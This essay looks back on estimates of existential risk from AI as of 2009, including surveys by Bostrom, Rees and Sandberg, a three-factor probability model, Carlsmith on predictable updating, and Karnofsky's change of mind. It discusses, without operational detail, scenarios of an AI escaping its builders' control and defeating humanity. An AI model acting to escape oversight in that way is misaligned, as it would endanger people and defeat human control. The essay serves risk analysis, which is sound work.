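Bostrom's estimate in *Existential Risks* (2002) is probably the easiest to misquote. It covers any event that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. His subjective opinion was that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and he thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no deadline. In his rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly go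 extinct, badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and a simulation shutdown.

The astronomer Martin Rees gave a higher probability for a milder disaster. Issues in Science and Technology's *End of the world?* quotes his 2003 book, which put the odds that our present civilisation would survive the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". In an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he said he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely everyone would die. The book's dangers included superintelligent robots, according to The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*. But in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article summarising his fears, Rees (2003) wrote about engineered viruses and lone fanatics and didn't mention AI.

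The length of the period matters as much as the percentage. In a 2006 article on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, Bostrom cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction over the next 500 years above 30 percent. If the risk were the same in every century, 30 percent over 500 years would be about 7 percent per century. The Stern Review, a report on climate change for the British government, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, which comes to about 9.5 percent over a century. The review used this assumption to decide how much weight to give future generations and didn't claim to have measured the risk.

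At an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* includes a separate number for AI.

| Who gave the estimate | What it covers | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, cited in 2006 | Human extinction, any cause | 500 years | More than 30% |
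| Bostrom, 2002 | Extinction or permanent loss of potential, any cause | No limit | At least 25% |
| Martin Rees, 2003 | A collapse of civilisation, any cause | To 2100 | At least 50% |
| Stern Review, 2006 | Human extinction, any cause | 100 years | 9.5% (an assumption) |
| Oxford participants, 2008 | Human extinction, any cause | To 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Oxford participants, 2008 | Human extinction through superintelligent AI | To 2100 | 5% (median) |

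The Oxford participants' median probability that superintelligent AI would kill at least a billion people was 5 percent, the same as for extinction. For nuclear war, their medians were 10 percent for a billion deaths and 1 percent for extinction. They apparently thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war would leave survivors.

The 5 percent is a useful record of opinion but weak evidence about the risk. Like the results of the 2009 survey on general AI, it came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on the subject. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers and warned that some might have meant zero. Their report doesn't give the number of people who answered.

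### Three factors

A reader in 2009 could have made their own estimate of the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that human-level AI arrives this century, that people fail to control it if it arrives, and that this failure leads to a catastrophe. The inputs below are only illustrations.

| Reader | Human-level AI this century | Failure to control it, if it arrives | Catastrophe, if control fails | Result |
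|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Undecided | 50% | 30% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Worried | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% |

The worried reader's result is 196 times the doubtful reader's. Their disagreement about whether human-level AI will arrive accounts for a factor of only 4. The remaining factor of 49 comes from their disagreements about control and catastrophe, for which there was the least evidence in 2009.

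The evidence available in 2009 constrained the arrival estimate somewhat. Missed forecasts and experts' doubts made 99 percent hard to defend, and recent progress made 1 percent hard to defend too. A careful reader could still reasonably have chosen either 20 or 80 percent.

The early arguments about control were a reason not to put the probability of failure near zero. But there was no capable machine to test them on, so they gave little basis for choosing between 10 and 70 percent.

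The chance of a catastrophe once control fails was just as uncertain, and a later attempt to find a base rate shows how little history helps. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) estimated how often species go extinct because a newly capable species appears, using cases such as the large animals that died out after humans arrived. The estimates ranged from 0 to 67 percent. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 6.69 percent, but the geometric mean, which gives much less influence to the highest numbers, was 0.524 percent. The first is nearly 13 times the second, and the gap would remain even if an AI were much like a new species.

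A reader who couldn't choose between the three rows should have averaged them, weighting each by how likely it was to be right, rather than taking the middle one. Suppose they gave the doubtful and undecided rows a 45 percent chance each of being right, and the worried row 10 percent. Their overall credence would be about 6 percent, and nearly two-thirds of that would come from the worried row, even though they thought it the least likely. With equal weights, their overall credence would be almost 15 percent.

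Nobody in 2009 had enough evidence to support an extreme credence. To reach 90 percent, a reader had to assign each of the three factors about 97 percent. To reach 0.01 percent while giving human-level AI a 20 percent chance, they had to assign about 2 percent each to failure of control and the resulting catastrophe, which is very confident for a judgment about machines nobody had built. A few percent seems the easiest credence to defend, and it's hard to fault anyone who chose a figure between about 1 and 15 percent. Halving the odds at the bottom of that range and doubling them at the top, as a precaution against hindsight bias, widens it to roughly 0.5 to 26 percent. Throughout this wider range, the catastrophe is unlikely but still a serious possibility.

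### Too many steps, or too good a story

One objection to this method is that dividing an event into enough steps can make almost anything look improbable. Suppose a reader, if asked directly, would give failure of control a probability of 30 percent. If they instead divide it into five steps, such as the machine having a long-lasting goal and its builders missing the warning signs, and cautiously give each step 60 percent, the product is under 8 percent. To match their direct answer, they would have to give each step about 79 percent, which feels bold for a single guess about the future.

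People also tend to forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won, but judging the estimate by that result alone would be outcome bias. A fairer criticism, which anyone could have made in 2015, is that a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50 percent. Likewise, an AI that has escaped its builders' control is probably quite capable, so it is more likely to cause a catastrophe than an average AI would be.

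The opposite objection is that a vivid story makes a long chain of events seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities. This was an error, because a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break accompanied by an invasion. Similarly, each detail added to a story about paperclips makes that exact story less probable, even if it makes the story easier to picture.

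Stories could have distorted judgements of AI in either direction. Bostrom suggested that people overrate disasters that make good films, such as a war that human heroes win against robot warriors, and are likely to underrate sudden extinction without warning, which makes a poor film. A reader in 2009 might therefore have given too much credence to robot armies and too little to the quick, one-sided defeat that Yudkowsky feared.

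Three factors are a reasonable compromise because each is broad enough to include many scenarios. A reader could also have estimated the probability of the whole sequence directly, before multiplying anything, and looked for the cause if the two estimates were far apart.

### From 5 percent to 20

Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted it as having been a risk at the time, because people have to decide using the best estimate they have. Similarly, a credence in AI risk could have been reasonable in 2009 even if later evidence justified a higher one.

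Suppose a reader put the risk from AI at 5 percent in 2009 and puts it at 20 percent now. The odds have risen from 1:19 to 1:4, so the new evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 19/4, or 4.75. If, for example, the events since 2009 had a 95 percent chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe and a 20 percent chance otherwise, they would provide that ratio, and both estimates of the risk would be correct for their dates.

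But the reader shouldn't have expected such a rise. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in a 2023 essay on predictable changes of mind, a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. So nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their credence will ever grow *x* times larger. Someone at 5 percent should see at most a 25 percent chance of ever reaching 20 percent. In the example, the alarming events had about a 24 percent chance of happening, and without them the reader's credence would have dropped to about 0.3 percent.

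People who learn from the same events can be expected to change their estimates together. If that is why nearly everyone who said 5 percent in 2009 now says 20, a thousand such people are little more evidence that 5 percent was a mistake than one would be. The rise is a sign of an earlier mistake when it comes from events that the person had already expected.

Carlsmith found a mistake like this in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives an implied risk of less than 8 percent if such AI did arrive. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that figure implied. If he had expected to put the risk at 30 percent at that point, for instance,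 his overall estimate should already have been at least 19.5 percent. He could have found this inconsistency in 2021 without waiting for better AI, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

Some rises in estimated risk are predictable without being mistakes. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example about a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8 percent. There will be a sign a mile downstream if, and only if, there is no waterfall. The passenger expects to find no sign, which would raise the risk to 10 percent. The missing sign wouldn't justify a jump to 50 percent, because the passenger already thought a waterfall was likely.

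The same limit applies to the three readers in the table. If human-level AI arrived and they learned nothing else, the doubtful reader should go from 0.2 to 1 percent, and the undecided reader from 4.5 to 9. A doubtful reader who now says 20 percent can't explain the change by AI progress alone. Going from 1 to 20 percent requires further evidence about control or catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 25. The attack on Hugging Face might be some of that evidence, but many sceptics would deny that it was 25 times as likely in a world heading for disaster. If the reader can't find the rest of the evidence, the original 0.2 percent was probably too low, or the new 20 percent is too high.

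The same arithmetic applies to people who were nearly certain of doom. Anyone at 99 percent should have seen at most a 10 percent chance of ever falling to 90 percent. They also have to treat good news as evidence. Carlsmith once overheard a worried person say he would accept observations as reasons for concern, but only abstract arguments as reasons for comfort. That is inconsistent, because if an event would make doom more likely, its absence must make doom at least slightly less likely.

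However, people shouldn't read too much into old estimates. Most people who say "5 percent" haven't assigned probabilities to everything they might learn later, and someone who was simply wrong should change their mind at once, even if that makes their earlier estimate look careless.

### Worth paying for, still unlikely

Right after giving his 25 percent estimate, Bostrom wrote that even about 1 percent would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake. Homeowners buy fire insurance for a similar reason, even though they don't expect a fire.

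Governments had already accepted this reasoning for a smaller risk. According to Bostrom, an asteroid or comet at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or a 0.02 percent chance per century, and it would probably have to be larger to kill everyone. NASA still paid for a programme to track asteroids. Even the doubtful reader's 0.2 percent for AI is ten times the asteroid figure. The comparison is imperfect because astronomers can count asteroids and find the next one with a telescope, whereas nobody in 2009 knew what research on AI risk would achieve.

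Suppose 10 million dollars of research would reduce the risk of AI killing everyone by one part in a thousand. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009. If the risk was 4.5 percent, the research would save 306,000 lives on average, at a cost of about 33 dollars each. If it was 0.2 percent, the research would save 13,600, at about 735 dollars each. Both are low prices for saving a life. But the research might have no effect, or it could make things worse by helping someone build dangerous AI sooner. A donor therefore needed a view about the researchers as well as about the risk.

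Different actions also require different levels of confidence. A research grant costs little and does limited damage if the worry is mistaken. A worldwide ban on AI research in 2009 would have meant giving up better translation and medical software because of an untested argument. Beard and co-authors point out that how accurate an estimate of existential risk needs to be depends on its purpose. Policy makers may only need to know which of two disasters is more probable, while an insurer might need an accurate figure for each.

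The catastrophe is unlikely in all of these calculations. The undecided reader could sensibly have given money to AI safety research while being more than 95 percent confident that the catastrophe would never happen.

### A sceptical donor changes his mind

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, in 2007. People soon began asking him whether they should donate to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In June 2010, six months after the cut-off date, GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

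Karnofsky didn't explain his view in full until May 2012, well after the cut-off, when he made three main objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He argued that an all-powerful AI with carefully designed "friendly" goals would still be extremely dangerous, and he put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90 percent even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the design. He also thought the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool, like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. Finally, he found the Institute's scenario much more specific than it first appeared, and he was over 90 percent confident that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless or unimportant.

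Neither of these 90 percent figures is an estimate of the chance of doom. The figure for the "friendly" AI assumes that somebody builds and releases such a machine, and Karnofsky was more pessimistic about what would happen then than the people he was criticising. His other figure leaves an almost 10 percent chance that the Institute's central idea would matter, which is a lot for an idea about the survival of humanity.

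A careful reader could have made the tool objection in 2009. Google Maps already existed, and Yudkowsky had discussed in a 2008 blog post why people couldn't just build an AI that answers questions. Karnofsky noticed that Shane Legg, in the comments on that post, seemed to have something like a tool in mind. Karnofsky also pointed out that Omohundro's argument assumes an agent from the start.

The objection should have lowered a reader's credence, though not to zero. Suppose the undecided reader gave tools a 50 percent chance of being the main kind of powerful AI, and thought people would lose control of a tool only 5 percent of the time. The reader's estimate of the chance of losing control would fall from 30 to 17.5 percent, and of the overall risk from 4.5 to about 2.6 percent. Rejecting this adjustment because companies now sell agents would be hindsight bias.

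Karnofsky had doubts about the Institute but still called reducing the risk of global catastrophe a relatively promising cause for donors. He complained that the Institute had few impressive supporters and no good way to test its own progress. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, and noted that the Institute's leading figures rejected it too.

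By 2016 Karnofsky thought AI risk was an outstanding cause for Open Philanthropy. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explained that he had once taken the lack of expert support as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question or afraid of seeming unserious, and didn't necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss it. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and none of the criticisms Karnofsky read convinced him. Progress in deep learning also persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than the transparent tools he had hoped for.

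Most of this passes Carlsmith's test, because the reception of the book and the direction of AI research both surprised Karnofsky. A donor in 2009 had neither piece of evidence. But what Karnofsky learned in San Francisco didn't depend on any new technology. Someone could have asked AI researchers in 2009 and discovered that many had no worked-out answer to Omohundro's argument.

Karnofsky doubted that he had been careless, since he had discussed the arguments at length with their defenders and understood the basic logic. But he told Open Philanthropy's readers that his old views were probably not the best possible given the information available, and that some people who knew more had rationally disagreed with him at the time.
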